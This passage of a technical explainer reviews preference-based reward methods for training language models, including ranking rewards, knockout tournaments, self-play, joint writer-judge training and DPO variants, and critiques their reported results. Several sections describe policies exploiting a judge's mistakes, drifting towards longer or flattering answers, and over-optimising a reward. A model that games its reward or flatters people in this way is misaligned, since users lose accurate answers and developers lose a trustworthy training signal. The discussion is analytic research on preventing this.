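This is a fast approximation to the *Kemeny ranking*, the order that agrees with the most votes. In the example, it finds that order, which agrees with 16 of the 24 votes. Without this step, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues also claim that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another, but this is doubtful for self-competitive ranking. If the judge is consistent, eight answers compared with each other always get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 wins, whether the gaps in quality are large or tiny. Comparing answers with anchors can show the size of a gap, because the win counts of two answers differ by the number of anchors that fall between them in quality. But once every answer beats every anchor, all the answers tie, whereas ranking the policy's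 own answers against each other always separates them.

### The results for RRC

The policy in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. The judges were trained on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled comparisons. The table gives results with an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard 2, both judged by GPT-5, test open-ended chat, as does WildBench. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge and MATH-500 tests maths.

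| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 7.0 | 48.8 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| SimPO | 31.2 | 7.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 40.4 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no written reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
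| Wins among own answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Same, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Same, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. In the "verdict probability" rows, an answer's reward is the judge's probability that it beats the current policy's *greedy* answer, the one the policy writes by always choosing the most likely next word.

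Wang and colleagues highlight a rise in the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 41.3%. Counting wins against eight anchors accounts for 3.6 of those 5.5 points, and the votes account for the other 1.9. The score also rose from 30.9% to 35.8% with another policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a smaller judge. When the Llama policy answered without reasoning first, counting wins against anchors raised the score from 32.3% to 35.2%, but adding votes lowered it to 34.8%.

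Extra judge calls alone do not explain the improvement. With the smaller judge, Wang and colleagues gave the verdict-probability method as many calls as RRC, and it reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. Counting wins among the policy's own answers reached 36.4%, and counting wins against anchors reached 35.8%.

They conclude that rankings make better rewards than probabilities, but the number of opponents may matter more than that choice. If most verdict probabilities are close to 0 or 1, adding up the probabilities of beating eight anchors gives almost the same total as counting the wins. No experiment adds up probabilities this way, so the results cannot separate the benefit of eight opponents from the benefit of ignoring probabilities. The results do suggest that eight or sixteen opponents are enough. With 256 anchors, performance levelled off or dropped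 slightly, perhaps because many of the anchors were nearly the same.

The comparison with the scalar model is also slightly uneven, because the generative judge was trained on the labellers' written explanations as well as their choices, while the scalar model was trained only on the choices. DPO and SimPO had a different disadvantage, because they trained on a fixed set of pairs and not on the policy's new answers.

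The table also provides little evidence about over-optimisation. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on a validation set, using GPT-4o and the AlpacaEval 2 procedure. This selection would have hidden any decline towards the end of a run.

Performance was steady for values of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.5 but declined above 1, which Wang and colleagues attribute to amplified noise. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant multiplier, so the decline probably came from something other than the ranking. When the policy reasoned before answering, it also earned a separate reward of 1 for following the required format, and a large $\alpha$ may have outweighed that reward.

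### Knockout tournaments

Comparing all pairs takes a lot of compute when the answers are long. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write research reports using web search, and used tournaments to rank eight reports on the same question. *ArenaRL* (2026) had already used tournament ranking to train agents on open-ended tasks.

The simplest version shuffles the eight reports into four pairs, and a judge picks the better report in each pair using five to seven written criteria. The winner gets a point and goes through to the next round. After seven comparisons, one report has 3 points, one has 2, two have 1 and four have none. These points depend partly on the draw, because even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round and scoring nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore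 add up the points from several tournaments with new draws. In another version, the judge sees four reports at a time and sends two through.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded responses on Deep Research Bench, the main test. The policy scored 32.13 on it before training.

| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.60 | 32.14 |
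| One score per criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One score per criterion, normalised separately (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Wins over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournaments in pairs, five settings | 42.40 to 52.28 | 47.81 to 55.04 |
| Tournaments in groups of four, five settings | 41.17 to 49.99 | 46.04 to 55.09 |

Yang and colleagues report a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but that figure is the best tournament's lead over all pairs. GDPO scored slightly higher than all pairs, so the lead over the strongest baseline in the table is 4.38 points.

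Even that figure overstates the advantage, because it compares the best of ten tournament settings with single runs of each baseline. The average of the ten settings after 1,100 steps is 51.8, only about a point above GDPO. The results are also inconsistent. With tournaments in pairs, going from three repeats to four lowered the score from 52.28 to 46.33 after 600 steps but raised it from 47.81 to 55.04 after 1,100. Each figure comes from one training run, so much of this variation may be chance.

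Scores from Qwen3-30B, a judge not used in training, support the method better. At 600 steps, the tournament policies scored between 38.64 and 43.06, the all-pairs policy 35.50 and the best of the others 33.53. The policy trained on one score per criterion fell from first to last among the score-based methods, with 24.22, so part of its earlier success was probably specific to the judge used in training. On a separate medical benchmark, the best tournament setting beat the all-pairs policy by less than a point (52.54 against 51.69).

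It is odd that tournaments beat all pairs, since comparing every pair gives at least as much information about the order. Tournaments may do better because they reward the top of the group more heavily. With a perfect judge and many random brackets, the best report averages 3 points and the second best 1.43. On a scale where the best report gets 1 and the worst 0, the second best gets about 0.48 from tournaments and 0.86 from all-pairs wins. The policy would therefore learn mainly to imitate the best report in each group. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

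### The cost of more opponents

For eight answers to one prompt, these methods need the following number of judge calls:

| Method | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| One knockout tournament in pairs | 7 |
| A scalar score for each answer | 8 |
| One anchor, both orders | 16 |
| Three tournaments in pairs | 21 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 |
| Eight anchors, one order | 64 |
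| All pairs, one order, eight votes | 224 |
| Eight anchors, one order, eight votes | 512 |

The anchor method in *RRC* therefore needs no fewer calls than comparing all pairs, although Wang and colleagues present it as the more efficient option. They say the number of calls for all pairs grows like $m \log m$ for $m$ answers, but their own formula, $m(m-1)/2$, is quadratic. Anchors save calls only if there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ of them, which means at most three for a group of eight. For a group of 64, eight anchors need 512 calls if each pair is judged in one order, about a quarter as many as all pairs.

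Training time depends only loosely on the number of calls. Wang and colleagues report 8.2 hours with a scalar model, 10.6 hours with eight anchors and 13.2 hours with all pairs. Eight votes per comparison added only 1.2 hours to the anchor run, because eight copies of the judge ran in parallel while the policy was training. For the research reports, a run with one tournament per prompt took 59.7 hours, while methods that score reports separately averaged 11.5 hours with a similar number of calls. Comparing all pairs took 88.6 hours. Some of the gap may arise because the judge has to read two long reports for each comparison, and each tournament round can't start until the previous one finishes.

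The option that uses the least compute is to sample one answer from the group and compare the others with it. Song and colleagues note that compute then grows only in proportion to the size of the group, but researchers have not measured how much performance is lost.

### Circular preferences and training against oneself

A cycle may sometimes reflect what people really prefer, though rankings treat it as an error to repair. Suppose the egg question has a short, a thorough and a friendly answer, and 70% of people prefer short to thorough, 70% prefer thorough to friendly, and 70% prefer friendly to short. No scalar model can reproduce this cycle, because the short answer would have to score higher than itself. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, with a loss of 0.69, while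 a pairwise judge that predicts 0.7 for the preferred answer in each pair has a loss of 0.61.

The pairwise judge represents the cycle correctly, but this does not determine which answer the policy should write. If the anchor is the short answer, the policy learns to write the friendly answer, although 70% of people would prefer the thorough answer to the friendly one. With a different anchor, the policy would learn a different answer, and most people would still prefer one of the others.

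Munos and colleagues (2023) proposed a way out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to write the answer that people prefer, and look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no other policy can beat it more than half the time. In practice, both players also incur a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the egg example, without this penalty, the equilibrium policy writes each of the three answers a third of the time. Against the short answer, it wins 50%, 30% or 70% of comparisons, depending on which answer it writes, for an average of 50%. It also averages 50% against each of the other two answers.

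When preferences form an uneven cycle, the equilibrium and the scalar model can favour different answers. Suppose 90% of people prefer a short answer to a thorough one, but only 60% prefer the thorough answer to a friendly one, and 60% prefer the friendly answer to the short one. The short answer wins 65% of its comparisons on average, the friendly one 50% and the thorough one 35%. Bradley-Terry scores rank the short answer first, and a policy trained hard on those scores would always write it, even though most people prefer the friendly one to it. The equilibrium policy writes the friendly answer two thirds of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time.

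If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always writes that answer, even if the margin is only 51% to 49%. The game therefore does not by itself prevent a weak preference from becoming a certainty. It also guarantees only that no other policy can beat the equilibrium policy under the judge's preferences, so that policy may still exploit the judge's mistakes.

To approach the equilibrium, the policy trains against its own current answers. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), a successor to this work, aims in each round $t$ for

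$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\; p(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

where $p(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a fresh answer from the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In the even cycle, suppose the policy writes the short answer half the time and the others a quarter each. The friendly answer then wins 55% of the time, the short one 50% and the thorough one 45%, so the friendly answer becomes more common. Once it dominates, the thorough answer starts to win. Updates like this can circle around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues counter this by making the opponent a blend of the current policy and the reference policy.

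The share of comparisons an answer wins against the policy's other answers estimates the same quantity, $p(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$. Self-competitive ranking and all-pairs rewards are therefore forms of self-play, apart from the repair of cycles. Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of opponent makes training noisier than fixed anchors do, because an answer that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn a low one later, once the policy has improved. In their results, fixed anchors did slightly better on most of the chat scores.

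Self-play also makes progress harder to see. When every answer is compared with every other, exactly half of all results are wins, so the average reward stays the same whether the policy improves or gets worse. Yang and colleagues face a similar problem with tournaments and do not use the reward curve to decide whether training has converged.

One direct comparison gives little evidence that self-play produces better assistants. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with either SPPO or DPO on freshly sampled answers. SPPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 46.4%, and repeated DPO raised it to 47.2%. Neither benchmark in that comparison singles out prompts with circular preferences, where the equilibrium should matter most, though such prompts may be uncommon.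 The cycles that Tripathi and colleagues found came from language-model judges, and some were surely errors. A method will sometimes erase a real disagreement if it removes every cycle, and will sometimes learn from the judge's errors if it keeps them all.

### One model as writer and judge

All of these methods keep the judge frozen while the policy changes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, argue that a frozen judge eventually falls behind, because it has to assess answers that are better and more varied than those it learned from. Their method trains one model to write answers and to judge them, in a single GRPO loop with three kinds of data:

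- For maths and coding problems, a program checks the answer and gives the reward.
- For preference data, the model reads a prompt with several existing answers and gives each a score. Its reward depends on whether the scores put the answers in the right order.
- For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, reads all eight in one prompt and scores them. Those scores become the rewards for the answers.

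The reward for judging is *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A model that gets two of three pairs right earns $(2-1)/3 = 0.33$. With two answers, the reward is 1 or −1, or 0 for a tie. The first 100 training steps use only the checkable problems and the preference data, so that the model learns to judge before its own verdicts are used for training. Training uses no KL penalty.

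The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base. For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a separate generative judge on the same preference data and used it to train the policy. Switching to URPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 42.24 to 44.84 and the average over six maths benchmarks from 32.66 to 35.66. On RewardBench, the separate judge scored 83.55 and URPO 85.15.

The two headline figures for URPO come from different runs, though. The model that scored 85.15 on RewardBench trained without open-ended prompts, so it never learned from its own judgements, and it scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues do not give a RewardBench score for the run that reached 44.84 on AlpacaEval. A third run, with open-ended prompts but no maths or coding, comes closest to showing both abilities in one model. It scored 43.11 on AlpacaEval and 84.70 on RewardBench, higher than the pipeline with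 a separate judge on both, but its maths average fell to 28.58.

The results therefore give stronger support to training on mixed data than to the idea that writing and judging improve each other. The policy in the URPO runs also trained on preference data, unlike the policy in the comparison runs, so some of the gain may come from that extra training. Results from other starting models are mostly positive but uneven. With Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval rose from 36.77 to 39.25 while the maths average barely changed.

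Without human preferences, the model scored 62.39 on RewardBench, little better than the untrained base model's 57.22. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot learn to judge reliably from its own rewards alone, and that it needs outside labels to stop it from exploiting its own weaknesses.

RewardBench does not test the main claim, however, because its answers come from other models and never change. Testing whether the judge stays accurate as the policy changes would require fresh labels on the policy's latest answers at several points in training. Lu and colleagues do not report such a test or any measure of calibration.

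The training signal gives little reason to expect calibrated scores. Kendall's tau is the same whether the model scores two answers 7 and 7.1 or 2 and 9, so it doesn't tie the size of a gap to a probability. But GRPO uses those gaps to compute advantages. If a model scores three answers 9, 8.9 and 2, the first two get almost equal advantages, but if it scores them 9, 3 and 2, the second gets a negative advantage, like the third. Both sets of scores earn the full reward for judging. Judging all the answers together takes less computation, since a group of eight needs only one long call, but an answer's score may also depend on which others are in the list.

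### Updating a separate judge in turn

*Mutual-Taught* alternately updates a policy and a judge without new human labels. The judge is an ordinary scalar reward model. First, the policy generates five answers per prompt, the judge ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The judge is then trained on pairs of answers, one from the new policy and one from the old, with the new policy's answer always labelled as better. Finally, the policy is trained again with the updated judge.

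As safeguards, Shi and colleagues save several checkpoints and keep the one that beats the previous policy most often according to the current judge, and they stop if its win rate is below 60%. They also drop pairs in which the judge prefers the old answer by more than one standard deviation of its scores. The judge's training data includes some of its own earlier rankings so that it doesn't lose what it learned earlier. Training without the new-against-old pairs lowered the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 6.3 points.

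After two policy updates, with one judge update between them, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a frozen judge reached 47.2%. The judge's RewardBench accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0% over two updates, and nearly all of that gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 98.2%, and accuracy on safety was the same at the end as at the start.

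Shi and colleagues tested the judge on the policy's new outputs. After two rounds, the policy wrote answers to 2,000 prompts, and the original and updated judges each picked the best answer to every prompt. GPT-4 preferred the updated judges' picks more often than the original's, and the advantage grew with each update. A different policy, Mistral 7B, reached 42.0% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the original judge and 46.8% when trained with the judge from the second update. This is better evidence than anything in *URPO* that a judge can stay accurate as the policy changes, but it concerns only the choice of the best answer. Shi and colleagues did not measure calibration either.

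The labels could well make calibration worse. If people would prefer the new answer in 65% of pairs, the correct win probability is 0.65, but after filtering, every label records a win for the new answer. The better the judge can recognise the new policy's style, the closer the Bradley-Terry loss pushes its prediction to 1. A judge trained this way could become better at picking the best of several answers while also becoming more overconfident.

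### Errors that writer and judge share

The new-against-old labels are correct only if the policy has really improved, but the policy's update maximised the current judge's preferences. If that judge slightly overrates long answers, the new answers will tend to be longer, and the next judge will learn from thousands of examples in which the longer answer is labelled "better". The filter helps little because it relies on the same biased judge. In the *Mutual-Taught* experiment, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,899 to 2,177 characters. This process could explain the increase, but so could more complete answers, and the reported win rate corrects for length. Shi and colleagues warn that over-optimisation may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

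An example shows how the feedback can speed up. Suppose the judge prefers flattering answers to plain ones 60% of the time when they are otherwise equal. Under the SPPO update, the log-odds of the policy writing a flattering answer rise by $0.1\eta$ per round, and they keep rising at that rate if the judge is frozen. If the judge instead learns from the policy's new answers and comes to prefer flattery 70% of the time, the rate doubles to $0.2\eta$. The policy then produces flattering answers even more often, which can strengthen the judge's preference again.

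When the same weights both write and judge, the two roles can also share factual errors. If a model's answer is that a soft-boiled egg takes twenty minutes, it is likely to rank that answer above the correct one. Voting cannot correct such a mistake. The checkable problems in *URPO* can correct errors in maths and code. Its human preference data provides some outside correction in other areas, but those preferences cover a fixed set of older answers.

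Neither experiment measured this directly. A useful test would be to run the same training with a frozen judge, an updated judge and a shared model, and have people label the policy's latest answers in each case. If errors were reinforcing each other, the updated or shared judge would agree with people less and less often on those answers while its RewardBench score held steady.

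## Training the policy directly on preference pairs

Every method so far needs a judge during training, even when the same model generates and evaluates the answers. DPO doesn't need one. In its basic form, developers fit the policy directly to a fixed set of labelled pairs, without generating new answers. This is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. But the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, so any error in the reward is also in the policy.

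### From the RLHF objective to DPO

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, this time with the constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

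Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

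The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that have become more likely since training began and negative for those that have become less likely. The *margin* of a pair is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Every margin starts at 0. Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so the pair affects the weights less as its margin grows.

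Unlike a scalar reward model's score, the implicit reward has a fixed zero on each prompt. Because the policy's probabilities sum to 1, the average of $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers is always 1. Rewards are still not comparable across prompts, because a good answer cannot become much more likely on prompts the reference policy already answers well, so its implicit reward stays near 0.

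DPO and two-stage RLHF lead to the same policy only under strong assumptions: the preferences must determine the reward of every answer, and the policy must be able to represent any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a network with a limited number of weights can express only some reward functions as implicit rewards. If the true reward is not among them, DPO can only approximate it.

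The KL penalty also works differently in DPO. RLHF penalises the policy for drift at every step, using answers the policy has just written, whereas in DPO $\beta$ only scales the log-ratios of the two answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi note that the KL constraint therefore holds only at the exact solution and does not restrain the policy before training reaches it. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that DPO-type losses regularise the policy sub-optimally, and propose a loss that needs no implicit reward.

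### Equal margins and falling probabilities

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has changed the two answers' probabilities in one of these ways:

| | Log-ratio | New probability relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1**, preferred answer | +2 | 7.4 times as high |
| **Case 1**, rejected answer | −3 | 1/20 |
| **Case 2**, preferred answer | −5 | 1/148 |
| **Case 2**, rejected answer | −10 | 1/22,000 |

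In both cases the margin is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the loss is 0.47. In the second case the policy has almost stopped writing the preferred answer, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Raheja and Pochhi call this *likelihood displacement*.

In practice, DPO commonly lowers the implicit reward of preferred answers. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, tracked implicit rewards while training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO. The margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, but the preferred answers' reward fell below zero. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both generally fell, while an ordinary reward model's scores for the preferred summaries only fluctuated.

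The fall is not necessarily a fault. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 study of over-optimisation, point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first. Those answers then look like samples from the reference policy, and their average log-ratio is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

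Averaged over the reference model's answers, the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model is a negative KL divergence. It starts at zero, so it must fall when the policy changes, even if the change is an improvement. In one set of experiments, win rates rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely, then fell.

The fall in the preferred answer's probability matters more when few answers are acceptable. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Xiao and colleagues' model scored 28.1 before preference training and 21.8 after DPO. They suggest that in maths the preferred answer is often the correct one, so lowering its probability directly harms accuracy. A Reddit post can be summarised well in many ways, so some of the lost probability can go to other good summaries.

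### IPO, SLiC and one-sided labels

Two other methods keep DPO's margin, $m$, but change the loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $(m-1)^2$, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses $\max(0, 1-m)$. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, so pairs at or above that margin no longer affect training. IPO's loss rises again above 1, so training pushes larger margins back towards 1.

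The difference matters because most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every choice looks unanimous. If many people labelled the same pair and a share $p$ preferred answer A, the best margin for DPO would be the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For IPO it would be $2p-1$, the value that minimises $p(m-1)^2+(1-p)(m+1)^2$. The table shows how far the policy's odds of writing A over B would have to move from the reference policy's odds to reach each margin at $\beta = 0.1$.

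| Share preferring A | DPO margin | Change in odds | IPO margin | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 times | 0.4 | 55 times |
| 95% | 2.94 | 6 trillion times | 0.9 | 8,100 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 1 | 22,000 times |

When all annotators prefer the same response in a pair, DPO has no finite optimum for that pair at any positive $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ slows the policy's approach to certainty but does not change the limit. In practice, training ends before the policy reaches that limit. The network also shares its weights across prompts, so opposite labels on similar prompts partly act like mixed labels on one prompt, which restrains the policy. The score gap in a Bradley-Terry reward model has no finite optimum on such a pair either, but developers can stop fitting the model while its scores are moderate and then choose $\beta$ separately.

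The IPO and SLiC losses still depend only on the difference between the log-ratios. In both cases of the earlier example, the IPO loss is 0.25 and the SLiC loss is 0.5, so neither loss stops the preferred answer from becoming less likely.

Values of $\beta$ are also hard to compare between papers. Rafailov and colleagues write IPO with a target difference of $1/\beta$ between the log-ratios, while Xiao and colleagues use $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are 10 and 5 respectively.

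### The calibration of the implicit reward

A DPO-trained policy also predicts preferences, because $\sigma$ of the margin is its predicted win probability. The loss trains that prediction in the same way as a Bradley-Terry model's, so the formula itself does not make it badly calibrated. But the policy can change its prediction only by changing the probabilities it gives the answers. To give one answer a win probability of 0.9, a scalar model needs a score difference of 2.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, a DPO policy needs log-ratios that differ by 22, which changes its odds between the two answers by a factor of 3.5 billion relative to the reference model. Spread over 200 tokens, that difference is only about 0.11 per token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* notes that a reward model can produce large differences with its output layer alone, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities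 of many tokens.

Developers who stop early to protect the policy will therefore tend to get an underconfident judge, while those who train for long on one-sided labels will tend to get an overconfident one. Temperature scaling could correct the judge's probabilities afterwards without changing the policy. IPO also requires a different conversion from margin to probability. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a win probability of $(0.4+1)/2 = 0.7$, whereas applying $\sigma$ to it would give 0.60.

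There are few direct measurements of how well the implicit reward is calibrated. Raheja and Pochhi state that it is poorly calibrated for answers that are rare under the reference policy. This is plausible, since a small error in a tiny probability changes the log-ratio a lot, but that argument is not empirical evidence.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean removing a bias towards long answers. It found that DPO-based models were worse judges overall than Bradley-Terry models, though the comparison was noisy because some of the reference policies were unavailable. A simple length penalty had almost no effect on most of the DPO-based models because it was small compared with their log-ratios.

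### How well the implicit reward generalises

The evidence on accuracy for new answers is much better. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and scalar reward models from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same data and loss. The two types differed only in how they computed the reward. The table gives average accuracy.

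| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward is clearly worse when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. After maths training, it was hardly better than guessing on maths answers from another source. However, it was 10 points better when models trained on chat judged maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result.

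One possible explanation for the implicit reward's weakness relative to a scalar reward model is how an update affects answers outside the pair. A scalar model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the text, which largely reflects its meaning, so raising the score of one good answer also raises the scores of others that mean the same. The implicit reward depends on the exact words. Suppose an update makes "Boil it for six minutes" more likely. "Six minutes is enough" gives the same advice, but making "Boil" more likely as the first word can make "Six" less likely, and the second answer with it.

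In a small experiment, scalar and implicit models learned to prefer four hand-written statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement. Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate on the original statements. On paraphrases, the scalar models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had led the implicit models to rank most paraphrased pairs the wrong way round. Using only eight statements exaggerates the effect, and the drop in accuracy on real chat data was far smaller.

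Razin and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that a DPO policy has the harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model, but could not produce any correct routes itself. They also report that a generative judge whose score is the probability of "Yes" generalised like the scalar models. Pairwise-RL also derives its judge's verdicts from token probabilities, but gives the judge two answers at once.

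Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, also found that the implicit reward generalises less well than a separate reward model, and they recommend using a separate one to label new pairs between rounds of DPO. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* trained both kinds of model on the same pairs in the same order, and the implicit reward had lower validation accuracy at three model sizes and with four random seeds.

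By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that the implicit reward avoids the usual shift between a reward model's training data and the policy's answers, because it stays aligned with the policy throughout. The implicit reward does follow the policy by definition, but it measures only how much more likely an answer has become. If the policy drifts towards bad answers, the implicit reward therefore rates them highly.

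### Fixing the scale with Cal-DPO

Xiao and colleagues try to stop the fall in the preferred answers' probability by giving each log-ratio a target of its own. Their method, Cal-DPO, would ideally set the log-ratio of every answer equal to its true reward divided by $\beta$. Since the true reward is unknown, they assign $\tfrac12$ to each preferred answer and $-\tfrac12$ to each rejected one. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the two log-ratios, the loss is

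$$-\log\sigma(h_w - h_l) + \Big(h_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(h_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the targets are +5 and −5. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 give squared penalties totalling 13, while log-ratios of −5 and −10 give 125, so the two cases are no longer equivalent. The first term is only 0.007 in both cases, so at this $\beta$ Cal-DPO is almost entirely a regression towards fixed targets.

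This calibrates the scale, but it doesn't make win probabilities match how often people choose an answer. If each pair has one label, a pair that 95% of people would decide the same way has the same target as a pair that splits them 55 to 45. Xiao and colleagues don't report the resulting judge's calibration error.

The method worked well for training the policy. The GSM8K score rose to 34.9, against 21.8 with DPO, and the score on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, rose from 10.5 to 21.7. However, SLiC reached 33.7 on GSM8K with a loss that depends only on the difference between log-ratios. Some of the benefit in maths may therefore come from not pushing pairs apart indefinitely, and a fixed scale is only one way to prevent that.

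### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether direct methods produce the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had found with a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 Turbo, the gold evaluator, compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, at four checkpoints during a single pass through the data and again at the end. The models are old and small, so the study now matters mainly for its design and the pattern of its results.

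With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. The runs with small $\beta$, which let the policy move furthest, often reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data. After that, the divergence kept rising while the summaries got worse. Overfitting from repeated examples cannot explain this, because the models had not yet seen any pair twice.

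The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point, performed worst and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO over-optimised least, and hardly at all with the largest model. That fits its loss, which stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin reaches 1. IPO runs also ended at a lower KL divergence for the same $\beta$, so part of IPO's apparent robustness comes from the policy having moved less.

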